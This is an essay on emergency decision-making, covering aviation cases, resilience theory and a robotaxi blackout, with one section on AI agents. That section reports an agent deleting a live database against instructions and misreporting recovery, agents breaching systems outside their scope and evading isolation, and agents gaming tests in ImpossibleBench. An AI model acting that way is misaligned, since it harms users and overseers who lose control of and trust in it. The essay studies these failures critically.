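An agent that fails a benchmark can usually start again. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent. But in an emergency, a failed attempt may make further attempts impossible.

If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that a failed attempt causes irreversible damage, the chance of succeeding before such damage occurs is

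P = p / (p + (1 − p) × c),

provided there is no limit on time. The table shows the result for p = 30 percent.

| Chance that a failed attempt does irreversible damage | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent |
| 5 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 68 percent |
| 100 percent | 30 percent |

The same ability can therefore look almost perfect in a test and poor in an emergency. Small steps help because they reduce c. The crew of United 232 could try a slight change in thrust at altitude and see how the aircraft responded, but they couldn't try the landing this way. Small steps also take time, which the formula doesn't include.

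An agent working on live software may cause only a short delay if it restarts the wrong server, but it can't undo deleting the only copy of a database. Researchers avoid this problem by running the benchmarks on systems they can rebuild. In a hospital or a power plant, some actions have physical effects that nobody can reverse.

Benchmarks also show clearly when an agent has succeeded, because the game moves to the next level or a program checks that the service is working. In an emergency, the wrong action can seem to work for a while, as when raising the nose silenced the stall warning on Air France 447. An agent that treated the end of the warning as success would have learned to keep the aircraft in the stall. To avoid that, it would need an independent measure of progress, such as whether the aircraft had stopped losing height.

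## Deciding which goal to give up and when to leave the procedure

The crew of United 232 and the staff at Fukushima Daini had to work out how to reach goals that nobody questioned. In other emergencies, people can see several options, but each means giving up something they normally protect. On an ordinary flight, a crew can keep everyone safe, bring the aircraft back undamaged, follow the procedures and land at the planned airport. After a serious failure, these goals may conflict, and the crew then has to judge which to give up.

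In a sacrifice decision, people give up a lesser goal to protect a more important one. Such decisions are hard partly because the loss is certain, while people may never see the benefit. A captain who turns back because of a faint burning smell delays 200 passengers. If mechanics find a scorched wire, nobody can say whether it would have started a fire.

### Dekker's dilemma

Procedures settle many of these choices in advance, when nobody is under pressure. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) draws on earlier work by Woods and Shattuck to describe the dilemma operators face when a procedure may not fit the situation. If they keep following a procedure that no longer fits, they may cause an accident, and others will blame them for being inflexible. They may also cause one by departing from the procedure without fully understanding the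 situation, and then they will be blamed for breaking the rules.

Dekker's main example is the 1998 crash of a Swissair aircraft into the sea near Halifax, Canada, which killed all 229 people on board. The pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke. According to a newspaper account that Dekker cites, the copilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on completing the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about the fuel. The fire spread until the aircraft became uncontrollable.

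The copilot looks right in hindsight, but the crew didn't know how bad the fire was, how long they could keep flying, or whether they could land without dumping fuel. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew could not have landed at Halifax in time even if they had headed there as soon as they noticed the smell. The case illustrates the dilemma well but doesn't show that adapting would have saved anyone.

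After an accident, organizations often demand stricter compliance. When US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, a headquarters in Europe sent out several inches of new rules. Dekker thinks such reactions misunderstand how people use procedures. He describes mechanics who may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults, without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanics followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the obstacles. He also notes that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding one after a crash isn't enough to show that it was a cause.

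According to Dekker, pressure to comply makes operators wait for more evidence before they adapt. A simple model shows why. Let p be the probability, in the operator's estimate, that the procedure no longer fits. Following a procedure that doesn't fit causes a loss F, departing from one that does fit causes a loss D, and the right choice costs nothing. Departing is then better if

p × F > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + F).

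If F is 90 and D is 10, in arbitrary units, the operator should depart from the procedure once p exceeds 10 percent. If the employer punishes wrong departures, and the operator dreads this punishment as much as a further loss of 30, the operator's own threshold rises to 40 / 130, or 31 percent. The physical danger is the same, but the operator now waits for much stronger evidence, and in a fire the wait may use up the time needed to adapt. Punishing rigidity instead would lower the threshold and produce more failed adaptations. Dekker therefore wants organizations to improve operators' skill at judging when and how to adapt, and to find out why practice differs from procedure.

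To decide at the time whether to leave a procedure, operators need to know whether its assumptions still hold, how long each option will stay open, and whether they can undo a deviation that goes wrong. Temperature sensors behind the ceiling panels might have given the Swissair crew some of this information. Operators also need to know the purpose of each step. A pilot who knows that dumping fuel makes landing easier can weigh that benefit against the minutes it takes.

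### Emergency authority

Aviation law removes part of the dilemma by allowing pilots to break some rules in an emergency. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US regulation, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations, which contains the general flight rules, as far as the emergency requires. The authorities can ask for a written report afterwards.

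The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who uses this authority to deviate from an air traffic control clearance must tell controllers as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way. The pilot does not need permission first, because asking could take longer than the emergency allows.

A pilot's authority to deviate from rules in an emergency is broad, but it doesn't cover rules unrelated to the emergency, or breaking rules to save time when nothing is wrong. A pilot who is allowed to deviate must also decide whether to do so. A captain with smoke in the cockpit, for example, still has to judge whether leaving the checklist will help.

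### US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of Canada geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives a timeline of what followed.

| Seconds after the captain said "birds" | Event |
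|---|---|
| 1 | The birds hit the aircraft, 2,818 feet above the ground |
| 11 | The captain starts the auxiliary power unit |
| 13 | He takes over control from the first officer |
| 18 | He asks for the checklist for a loss of thrust in both engines |
| 23 | He starts to tell the controller that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 40 | The first officer begins the checklist |
| 60 | The captain declines a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson River |
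| 100 | He asks about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey |
| 138 | He tells the controller that they will be in the Hudson |
| 213 | The aircraft touches down on the water |

The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had three possible places to land. When the birds struck, the nearest end of a LaGuardia runway was about 4.5 miles away, but the aircraft was flying away from it. Teterboro was about 9.5 miles away. The Hudson was long, wide and smooth, but landing there would mean giving up the aircraft.

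Sullenberger later said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice." If he had found halfway that he couldn't reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. Before turning back, he also had to be sure that he could line up with the runway, touch down gently enough to keep the landing gear from collapsing, and stop in time. The NTSB adds that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan and endangered people on the ground. He was confident that he could land on the water.

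He made this choice in stages. He first intended to turn back, then mentioned the river as a possibility, and asked about Teterboro before ruling it out. Meanwhile, the first officer kept trying to restart the engines, because a successful restart would have made the sacrifice unnecessary.

The three-page checklist was a poor fit because Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has much longer to act. One step called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. In training, US Airways crews had practiced losing both engines at 25,000 feet, and they always got at least one running again. They had never had to practice landing without engines, or landing on water, in a simulator.

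Sullenberger departed from the order of the checklist by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small additional source of electricity, after 11 seconds. In the NTSB's outline of the checklist, starting it is the eleventh step, and the crew only got as far as the ninth. Because he started it early, the aircraft kept its main electrical power and its normal flight controls, including a protection that prevents a stall.

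Sullenberger thought he was keeping a safe speed, but in the last 200 feet of the descent he was 15 to 19 knots below the minimum speed the aircraft's computers recommended. The NTSB attributes this partly to stress and an excessive workload. The stall protection was active from 150 feet down to the water, so his early departure from the checklist helped protect the passengers from a later mistake.

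In terms of the model above, starting the unit early was an easy decision because D was close to zero. If the engines had recovered, he would have wasted a little fuel. For the river landing, either kind of mistake could have killed everyone on board.

Landing on the river was also more dangerous than the aircraft's certification suggested. The A320 was certified on the assumption that it would meet the water at an angle of half a degree. When investigators asked pilots to achieve that angle in a simulator, 11 of the 12 usable attempts came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. Flight 1549 hit at 3.4 degrees, which damaged the rear of the fuselage and made the rear life rafts unusable.

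Everyone survived, though five people had serious injuries. The NTSB credits both the crew's decisions and some luck. The aircraft carried extra rafts for long flights over water, though this route didn't require them. It came down near a ferry terminal in daylight, and the first ferry reached it within about four minutes. The same choice of where to land would have been no worse on a dark night far from any boats, but many people could have died.

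### Could they have reached a runway?

Investigators tested the alternatives in a simulator with pilots who had been told exactly what would happen. In 15 usable attempts, the pilots turned toward an airport as soon as the engines failed, and they landed successfully in eight. In one more attempt, they waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and choose what to do.

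| Runway | When the pilots turned | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediately | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediately | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro 19 | Immediately | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. The single delayed attempt is weak evidence for this, but the immediate turns are more informative. Pilots who expected the failure and turned without delay still missed the runway in almost half their attempts, so a surprised crew would probably have done worse.

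Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, later gave the same problem to flight-planning software that she and her colleagues had written several years before the accident. In less than a second, the software estimates how far the aircraft can glide, finds the runways within that range, ranks them, and calculates the shortest flyable path to the best one. Atkins found that the aircraft could have returned to LaGuardia if it had turned back within about 16 seconds.

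Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, found a longer window of 28 or 36 seconds. The two results are closer than they appear because the researchers start counting at different moments. Paul and colleagues count from when the captain said "birds." In her tests, Atkins counts from the aircraft's highest point, about 16 seconds later. Her last workable starting position has the same coordinates as their 28-second position.

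The two figures from Paul and colleagues reflect different assumptions about the glide ratio, the distance an aircraft covers for each foot of height it loses. With a ratio of 17.25 to 1, the last workable turn came at 28 seconds, and with 19 to 1 it came at 36. Turning also costs height. In a bank of angle θ, the glide ratio falls to

g(θ) = g₀ × cos θ,

where g₀ is the ratio in straight flight. A steeper bank makes the turn tighter but the descent faster. With g₀ at 17.25 and a bank of 30 degrees, the ratio is 14.9 and the turn has a radius of 7,766 feet. At 45 degrees, the ratio drops to 12.2 and the radius to 4,484 feet. The last possible returns all needed 45-degree banks, far steeper than airline pilots normally fly and close to the ground.

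After 28 seconds, Sullenberger was still making his first emergency call, and the first officer had not started the checklist. Software that had recognized the failure at once could have shown them a path to a runway while one still existed. Without it, they had to estimate the distance by looking out of the window.

### What the planners leave out

Pilots may not be able to land safely on a runway that calculations show is within reach. Paul and colleagues calculated that LaGuardia's runways 13 and 22 were both within reach for the first 20 seconds, yet pilots in the investigators' simulator who turned toward them immediately landed in only seven of 13 attempts. With the lower glide ratio, the software also ranked runway 22 above runway 13 during this period, although the pilots did better on runway 13. The attempts were too few to show that this ranking was wrong, but they suggest that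 it left out something that matters to a person flying the path.

The two programs also differ on which runway the aircraft could reach at 28 seconds. Atkins's program found only runway 22, while that of Paul and colleagues, using the lower glide ratio, found only runway 13. Both started from the same position but assumed different altitudes, directions, speeds and banks. A crew that received such a recommendation could not have known how much it depended on these assumptions.

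Paul and colleagues propose correcting the glide ratio in flight by comparing the expected descent with the actual one. This would account for wind, damage and any remaining thrust. However, their method uses about ten seconds of data, over a third of the 28 seconds available. The software also can't predict whether an engine will recover. On flight 1549, the left engine still produced a little thrust, and the crew kept trying to restart both engines because they didn't know how badly the birds had damaged them.

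The program Atkins used had no model of the Hudson or the surrounding terrain. It could help only if it found a reachable runway, so it would have been useless just when the crew had to consider the river. It ranked runways with a formula that gave a tenth of the weight to facilities such as those for repairing the aircraft. That preference is reasonable when choosing between two safe runways, but the program's options did not include giving up the aircraft to save the people in it.

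Later planners account for more goals, such as limiting the risk to people on the ground in Tekaslan and Atkins's *Gradient Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning*. A designer still has to decide how much of that risk to accept for a better chance of saving the passengers. The software can then apply that decision in less time than a pilot takes to speak, but it can't determine whether the designer would have decided differently in this emergency.

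Pilots seem to want this kind of help if it suits the situation. In the simulator tests with airline pilots reported in *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision aid* (Chen and Pritchett, 2001), an aid that only checked plans the pilots entered worsened their performance and increased their workload. To be practical, an aid had to suggest safe paths itself. The suggestions also had to fit the emergency, and in some emergencies the pilots were willing to exceed the aircraft's normal flight limits.

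### When AI agents get around obstacles

A planner of this kind leaves the decision to the pilot, while an AI agent can carry out its own plan. People want agents to get past obstacles such as a failed command or a missing file, which takes some of the same skill as improvisation. But someone may have put an obstacle there on purpose, and an agent that is good at getting past obstacles may bypass that one too.

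In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to make any changes without permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

More capable agents have since reached other organizations' systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found in *Brief independent investigation of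 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company made its own sacrifice decision, giving up a product launch because of harm that might never have happened.

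None of these agents' actions would meet the conditions that aviation law sets for a pilot to break a rule. As far as the published accounts show, there was no emergency that required immediate action. Lemkin's data was safe until the agent deleted it, and an unfinished test harms nobody. Unlike Sullenberger, who had no time to wait for an answer, the agents could have stopped and asked a person, with only some delay.

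### Poor judgment, bad goals or too much access

These incidents may show that agents have become ingenious without acquiring matching judgment. An agent that can find a way into a system doesn't necessarily recognize that it shouldn't be there. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute give this view some support. In a simulation, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

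The newer model was thus more than four times as likely to complete such an attack. This could reflect greater skill rather than worse judgment, because the older model may have tried just as often and failed. To tell which, we would need to know how often each model attempted an attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also switched off, so the figures don't measure how the released product behaves.

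Badly specified goals are another possible explanation. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. If developers reward agents for high scores, studying the scoring system can be an effective way to earn them. The agents may then have shown good judgment in pursuing the goal they had in practice, which was not the one the developers intended.

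A third explanation is that the agents had access they should never have had. Lemkin's agent could reach live data, and Anthropic's tests were connected to real organizations by mistake. This explains how the agents could cause harm but not why they did, since many programs have more access than they need and never misuse it.

These explanations can all be true of the same incident, but limiting access has a practical advantage because it works whether the cause is poor judgment or a bad goal. Lemkin's agent could not have deleted the live database for any reason if it had been unable to reach it. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated. As agents get better at finding gaps in access limits, their operators can rely less on those limits alone.

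### Testing whether agents stop and ask

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested how coding agents respond to conflicting demands. They gave agents a written description of what a program should do, along with automatic tests that contradicted it. An agent could pass the tests only by violating the description, and many did so instead of reporting the conflict. Some models cheated much less often when they had an explicit way to stop and ask for a person. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that agents sometimes fail to escalate partly because they have no clear way to do so.

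That benchmark and the AI Security Institute's simulation both measure whether agents go too far. An agent that stopped at every obstacle would score perfectly on both but be useless in an emergency. A test of judgment has to measure both errors Dekker describes.

| | The agent follows its instructions | The agent departs from them |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions still fit | Correct | Harmful or unnecessary deviation |
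| The instructions no longer fit | Failure to adapt | Helpful if the adaptation works |

An agent can also ask a person, but waiting for an answer may cause a loss of its own. In the model used earlier, following the procedure has an expected loss of p × F, and departing from it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × D. If the person would give the right answer, asking is best whenever the loss from the delay is smaller than both. With F at 90, D at 10 and p at 10 percent, both expected losses are 9. An agent tidying a database might lose 0.1 by waiting an hour, so it should ask. For an aircraft that has lost its engines, a delay of even ten seconds could cause a loss far greater than 9. A good test would therefore vary the time available and check whether the agent asks when there is enough time and otherwise acts on its own.

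### What strict limits prevent

A strict limit prevents both harmful and helpful deviations. The stall protection on flight 1549 imposed such a limit on a human pilot. It kept the aircraft from stalling when Sullenberger flew too slowly. In the last 100 feet, it also weakened his commands to raise the nose as he tried to soften the landing. Without the limit, he might have touched down more gently, or he might have stalled and dropped into the river.

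Airbus could justify this limit because its engineers understood stalls well. Limits are harder to set for an agent whose tasks vary. Suppose an agent runs a factory's cooling system and may not open a valve reserved for maintenance. The rule usually prevents accidents, but if a pipe bursts at night, opening the valve might save the pumps. The designers could add an exception for burst pipes or have a simpler backup controller take over, but both measures cover only what the designers foresaw. A general permission to break rules in an emergency would cover more, but it depends on the agent recognizing a real emergency, and the available tests don't show that agents can do this reliably.

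The strictest limits make most sense for actions that are irreversible and can wait. Agents can have more freedom with actions that are easy to reverse, such as Sullenberger's early start of the auxiliary power unit. The difficult cases are actions that are both irreversible and urgent. The evidence so far favors leaving these decisions to a person, but that only works if someone who understands the situation is available and can answer before the options run out.

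## Reserve capacity, saturation and help from others

Handing an urgent decision to a person works only if that person is free to make it. Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit. With only two, the checklists might have taken up all their attention and left nobody to look at the wing.

Capacity for maneuver is the response capability still available for the next demand. Saturation occurs when current demands have used it up. If two of a restaurant's three cooks are busy, the kitchen has one cook in reserve. Once all three are busy, the kitchen is saturated, even if every order so far has gone out on time.

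### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018, Woods published a theory of why some systems keep adapting for years while others adapt once and later collapse. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. Woods derives ten propositions from these assumptions. He calls them "proto-theorems" and thinks researchers still need to test them. They apply to any unit that adapts, whether a person, team, company or machine. The table paraphrases them, with invented examples from a city's fire service.

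| Group | Proposition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk of saturation | 1. Every unit can adapt only so far. | A station with two engines can attend two fires. |
| | 2. Some events fall outside that range and still demand a response. | A third fire starts. |
| | 3. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its range. | The station can call in off-duty crews. |
| Networks of units | 4. No unit can extend its range far enough alone, so units have to coordinate. | A warehouse fire needs several stations. |
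| | 5. Neighbors can share the risk of saturation, because what they do adds to a unit's remaining capacity or reduces it. | The next station can lend an engine or keep it. |
| | 6. Units that pursue their own goals put pressure on others, which then change how they work. | The city cuts the budget, and the station keeps fewer crews on call. |
| Getting around constraints | 7. Units need one kind of capacity for ordinary demands and another for when they are close to saturation, and each limits the other. | Money for quicker routine calls is not available for reserve crews. |
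| | 8. Each unit has a particular place in the network, and no place is best. | The commander sees the roof, while the crew inside feels the heat. |
| | 9. Every view is limited, and units learn more by comparing several. | The commander asks the crew what they notice. |
| | 10. Units misjudge how far they can adapt and have to keep correcting their estimate. | A station that has always coped expects to cope with anything. |

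The first two propositions follow almost directly from the assumptions. The fourth and fifth are bolder, because they imply that a unit's survival depends partly on whether its neighbors have spare capacity and are willing to share it, so building up its own reserves isn't enough to make it safe.

### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods and his colleague Matthieu Branlat identified three ways in which adaptive systems fail, and illustrated them with urban firefighting.

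In the first pattern, which they call decompensation, problems build up faster than the system can respond, until it has nothing left to respond with. Suppose a fire doubles in size every five minutes and extra engines take ten minutes to arrive. A commander who calls for them only when the need is certain will face a fire four times as large when they arrive. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve. According to Woods, the skill that protects against this pattern is anticipation.

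The second pattern is working at cross-purposes. Each group does its own job well but makes another group's job harder, such as when two crews spray water into a building from opposite sides and endanger each other. The remedy is the ability Woods calls synchronizing.

In the third pattern, people keep using methods that have stopped working. Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA, under pressure to keep to its schedule, had discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. An organization avoids this by revising its understanding as evidence accumulates, before an accident forces it to.

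Units in a hospital can work at cross-purposes. Stephens, Woods and Patterson (2015) studied "boarding," in which admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no ward has a bed for them. In Woods's summary of the study, each unit adapts to control its own risk of saturation, and this sometimes reduces another unit's ability to adapt.

Suppose an emergency department has 40 treatment places and patients stay for an average of four hours, so it can take ten new patients an hour. The wards keep their last free beds in case one of their own patients gets worse, so 12 admitted patients remain in the emergency department. The other 28 places are enough for only seven new patients an hour. If a bus crashes nearby, the emergency department will saturate while there are still empty beds on the wards. Each ward has a good reason to keep a reserve, but staff on a single ward can't easily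 see that the hospital's reserve is in the wrong place.

Counting empty beds can also understate a unit's reserve. Richard Cook (2006), in another study that Woods cites, described how intensive care staff keep track of which patients are "bumpable," meaning well enough to move out if a sicker one arrives. A full unit with two bumpable patients can still accept two sicker ones, but only because staff have already worked out whom to move.

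### Can the theory be tested?

The theory's scope makes it hard to refute. According to a plenary lecture abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, all adaptive systems at all scales must have graceful extensibility, and no system can remain viable in the long run without it. If we infer that a company had this ability because it survived, or lacked it because it collapsed, no company can count against the claim.

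Woods has set six requirements that any explanation of lasting adaptability should meet. The fourth, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), is that an explanation must offer units at any scale a positive means of adjusting how they adapt. This requirement helps researchers compare explanations, but it doesn't specify what observation would prove the theory wrong.

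Moerman (2022) made an early attempt to test the theory against a real case, the Fyra V250 high-speed train, which entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels in December 2012, five years late. One train lost a base plate because of ice, others kept breaking down, and in less than six weeks all of them were out of service. Moerman divided the ten propositions into 24 more specific patterns, looked for each in documents and recordings about the project, and found 21 of them.

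As the trains became less reliable, the operators set up a helpdesk for drivers and put extra staff on the platforms, which fits the proposition that units try to extend their range. But the operators had no replacement service ready, and the manufacturer did not share everything it knew about the defects.

A score of 21 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study covered one project, chosen because it had failed, and looked for patterns after the outcome was known. It had no successful train project for comparison, so we can't tell whether the same patterns would have appeared there too. Some patterns were almost certain to appear, because evidence that the companies coordinated badly counted as support for the claim that they needed to coordinate.

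The three patterns that Moerman did not fully find are among the most distinctive parts of the theory. They are tracking how much capacity for maneuver remains, defining risk by how much remains, and distinguishing ordinary capacity from capacity near saturation. One reason Moerman gives is that nobody yet has a way to measure capacity for maneuver in such a project.

A stronger test would measure the unused capacity of several organizations in advance, predict which would collapse under a growing load, and then check the predictions. Until someone does this, the theory is more useful for deciding what to look for than for making predictions. Engineers can already measure the reserve capacity of some machines, though.

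### Measuring what an aircraft has left

An actuator is a device that moves part of a machine, such as the elevator that raises or lowers an aircraft's nose. It can move only so far, and once it reaches its limit, the autopilot can demand more but won't get it. Engineers call this saturation too. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define the capacity for maneuver of actuator i as

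c_i = 1 − |u_i| / u_max,i,

where u_i is its current position and u_max,i the farthest it can go in either direction. If an elevator can move 25 degrees and has moved 20, then c is 0.2, so a fifth of its range is left. For the whole aircraft, they use the actuator with the least left at each moment, because one saturated control can be enough to lose control.

This makes Woods's concept measurable by narrowing it considerably. The formula measures how far a control can still move, not how much that movement would achieve. If damage has removed most of an elevator, half its range may still be unused, but using it would have little effect. The formula also covers only the controls that engineers listed. The crew of United 232 relied on steering with the throttles and on an off-duty pilot, and neither would have been on any such list.

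### Timing a handover

Today's autopilots disengage when they can no longer cope, which may return control to the pilot at the worst moment. Eraslan and colleagues tested whether the remaining capacity could indicate a better time to hand over control.

The researchers used a simple desktop simulation. A line with a circle in the middle moved up and down on a screen, and the aircraft's nose, shown as a blue ball, had to stay inside the circle. An autopilot flew at first. After 50 seconds, they suddenly made the simulated aircraft slower to respond and added a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound then signalled the participant to take over with a joystick.

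The 15 participants averaged about 23 years old, and only one was a pilot. Each flew with three timings of the sound, which came at the moment of the fault, 1.1 seconds after it, or 5.5 seconds after it. The 1.1-second timing was when a computer model detected that the remaining capacity was changing abnormally fast, by more than about three standard deviations from its usual rate.

| Who controls the aircraft after the fault | Tracking error | Handover disturbance | Remaining capacity score |
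|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot throughout | 478 | Not reported | 8.92 |
| Person, alerted after 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |
| Person, alerted at once | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Person, alerted by remaining capacity | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |

The tracking error, which measures how far the aircraft strayed from its target, was 27 percent lower with the capacity-based alert than with the autopilot alone. The evidence for the exact timing of the alert is weaker. The average errors for the late and capacity-based alerts differ by 35 points, but each average has a standard error of about 15. Eraslan and colleagues consider the difference between 354 and 348 insignificant.

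Handover disturbance is the increase in tracking error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. The differences on this measure are much larger, but it puts the late alert at a disadvantage. Participants in that condition took control an average of 6.6 seconds after the fault, so the failing autopilot was still flying for most of the ten seconds. The comparison between 82 and 26 is fairer because people were in control most of the time in both conditions. It suggests a short delay can make a handover smoother, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

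The autopilot also had the highest remaining capacity despite flying worst, because it barely used the controls and so had plenty of movement left. A large reserve is therefore not in itself a sign of safety. Woods's definition of the risk of saturation avoids this problem by comparing remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will require. The capacity scores are useful only for comparing the conditions, because the printed formulas, with the researchers' settings, can't produce a value above 1.33.

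A second test had only three participants and used a milder fault. The tracking error was again lower when a person took over, at 217 with the capacity-based alert and 408 with the autopilot alone. But the handover disturbance was about 200 with all three timings, and the remaining capacity didn't differ clearly between them. If the capacity-based timing has a benefit, it may be limited to severe faults.

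The computer decided when to sound the alert, so the participants never had to judge the remaining capacity themselves. This measure also would not have helped on Air France 447, where the autopilot disconnected because of bad speed readings, not because its controls were near their limits.

In another design, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot decides how much reserve it should hold. If the autopilot wants a control position u_a that would use up part of the reserve, the computer moves the control to

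u = (u_a + μ × u_b) / (1 + μ),

where u_b is the point at which the reserve begins and μ is a number the pilot sets. Suppose the reserve is the last quarter of the range, and the autopilot wants 95 percent. With μ at 0, it gets 95 percent, with μ at 1 it gets 85, and with μ at 4 it gets 79. The aircraft then follows its course less closely but can respond better to another fault. In effect, the pilot is making a small sacrifice decision.

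### The San Francisco blackout

A fleet of robotaxis can also share a reserve of people who help the cars remotely. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark across a large part of the city, and the outage affected mobile phone networks. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

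Waymo had prepared for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, as human drivers should, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars did not move until they got an answer.

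Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told a city hearing that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout without much trouble. By evening, they had reached so many dark intersections that their requests for remote help overwhelmed the system. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The company's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. That figure counts stops, not cars, since just over 800 robotaxis entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m. Each stop lasted two minutes or more, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article based on Fast Company's review of city records. At one point, six Waymo cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't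 give a failure rate, because a car that waited several minutes and then crossed could appear in both counts.

The city's emergency staff then had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts. He kept sending locations for the next three hours.

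Waymo initially kept its service running because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It also relied on the utility's estimates of when the power would return, which were too optimistic. That evening it suspended the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

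All three of Woods's patterns fit these events. Requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. Each car stopped as a precaution, but together they blocked other traffic, including ambulances and fire trucks. Waymo was still using a confirmation rule from its early deployment, which had worked in smaller outages. But a good fit is easy to find afterwards, as in the Fyra study. A stricter test is whether Waymo could have predicted the problem from figures it had before the blackout.

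### When every car needs help at once

A short calculation can answer that. Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes on average before they need help, then wait R minutes until an assistant has dealt with the request. Each car sends one request every Z + R minutes, so the fleet sends N / (Z + R) requests a minute. If the assistants are fully occupied and the queue is neither growing nor shrinking, this must equal X, the number they can deal with per minute. Solving for the wait gives

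R = N / X − Z.

About 800 cars entered the outage zone. If 70 assistants each need half a minute per request, they can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, a car might need help once an hour. The formula then gives a negative wait of about −54 minutes, which means that the assistants have time to spare and no queue forms. The car waits only the half minute it takes to handle its request. If each car instead needs help after one minute of driving, the wait becomes 800 / 140 − 1, or about 4.7 minutes.

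| Driving time between requests | Wait for each request | Cars stopped at any moment | Share of the assistants' capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 7 | 9 percent |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 38 | 54 percent |
| 5 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 100 | 100 percent |
| 3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 380 | 100 percent |
| 1 minute | 4.7 minutes | 660 | 100 percent |

These are the shortest possible average waits. Real requests come at irregular intervals, so small queues would form sooner.

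From the first row to the second, the load on the assistants increases almost sixfold, but the wait stays the same. A manager who monitored only waiting times would see no warning until most of the reserve was gone. The manager might decide that assistants who are busy 9 percent of the time are a waste of money. With ten assistants instead of 70, the ordinary wait would hardly change, since they would be busy only two-thirds of the time. But in a blackout that made each car need help after a minute of driving, the wait would rise to 39 minutes.

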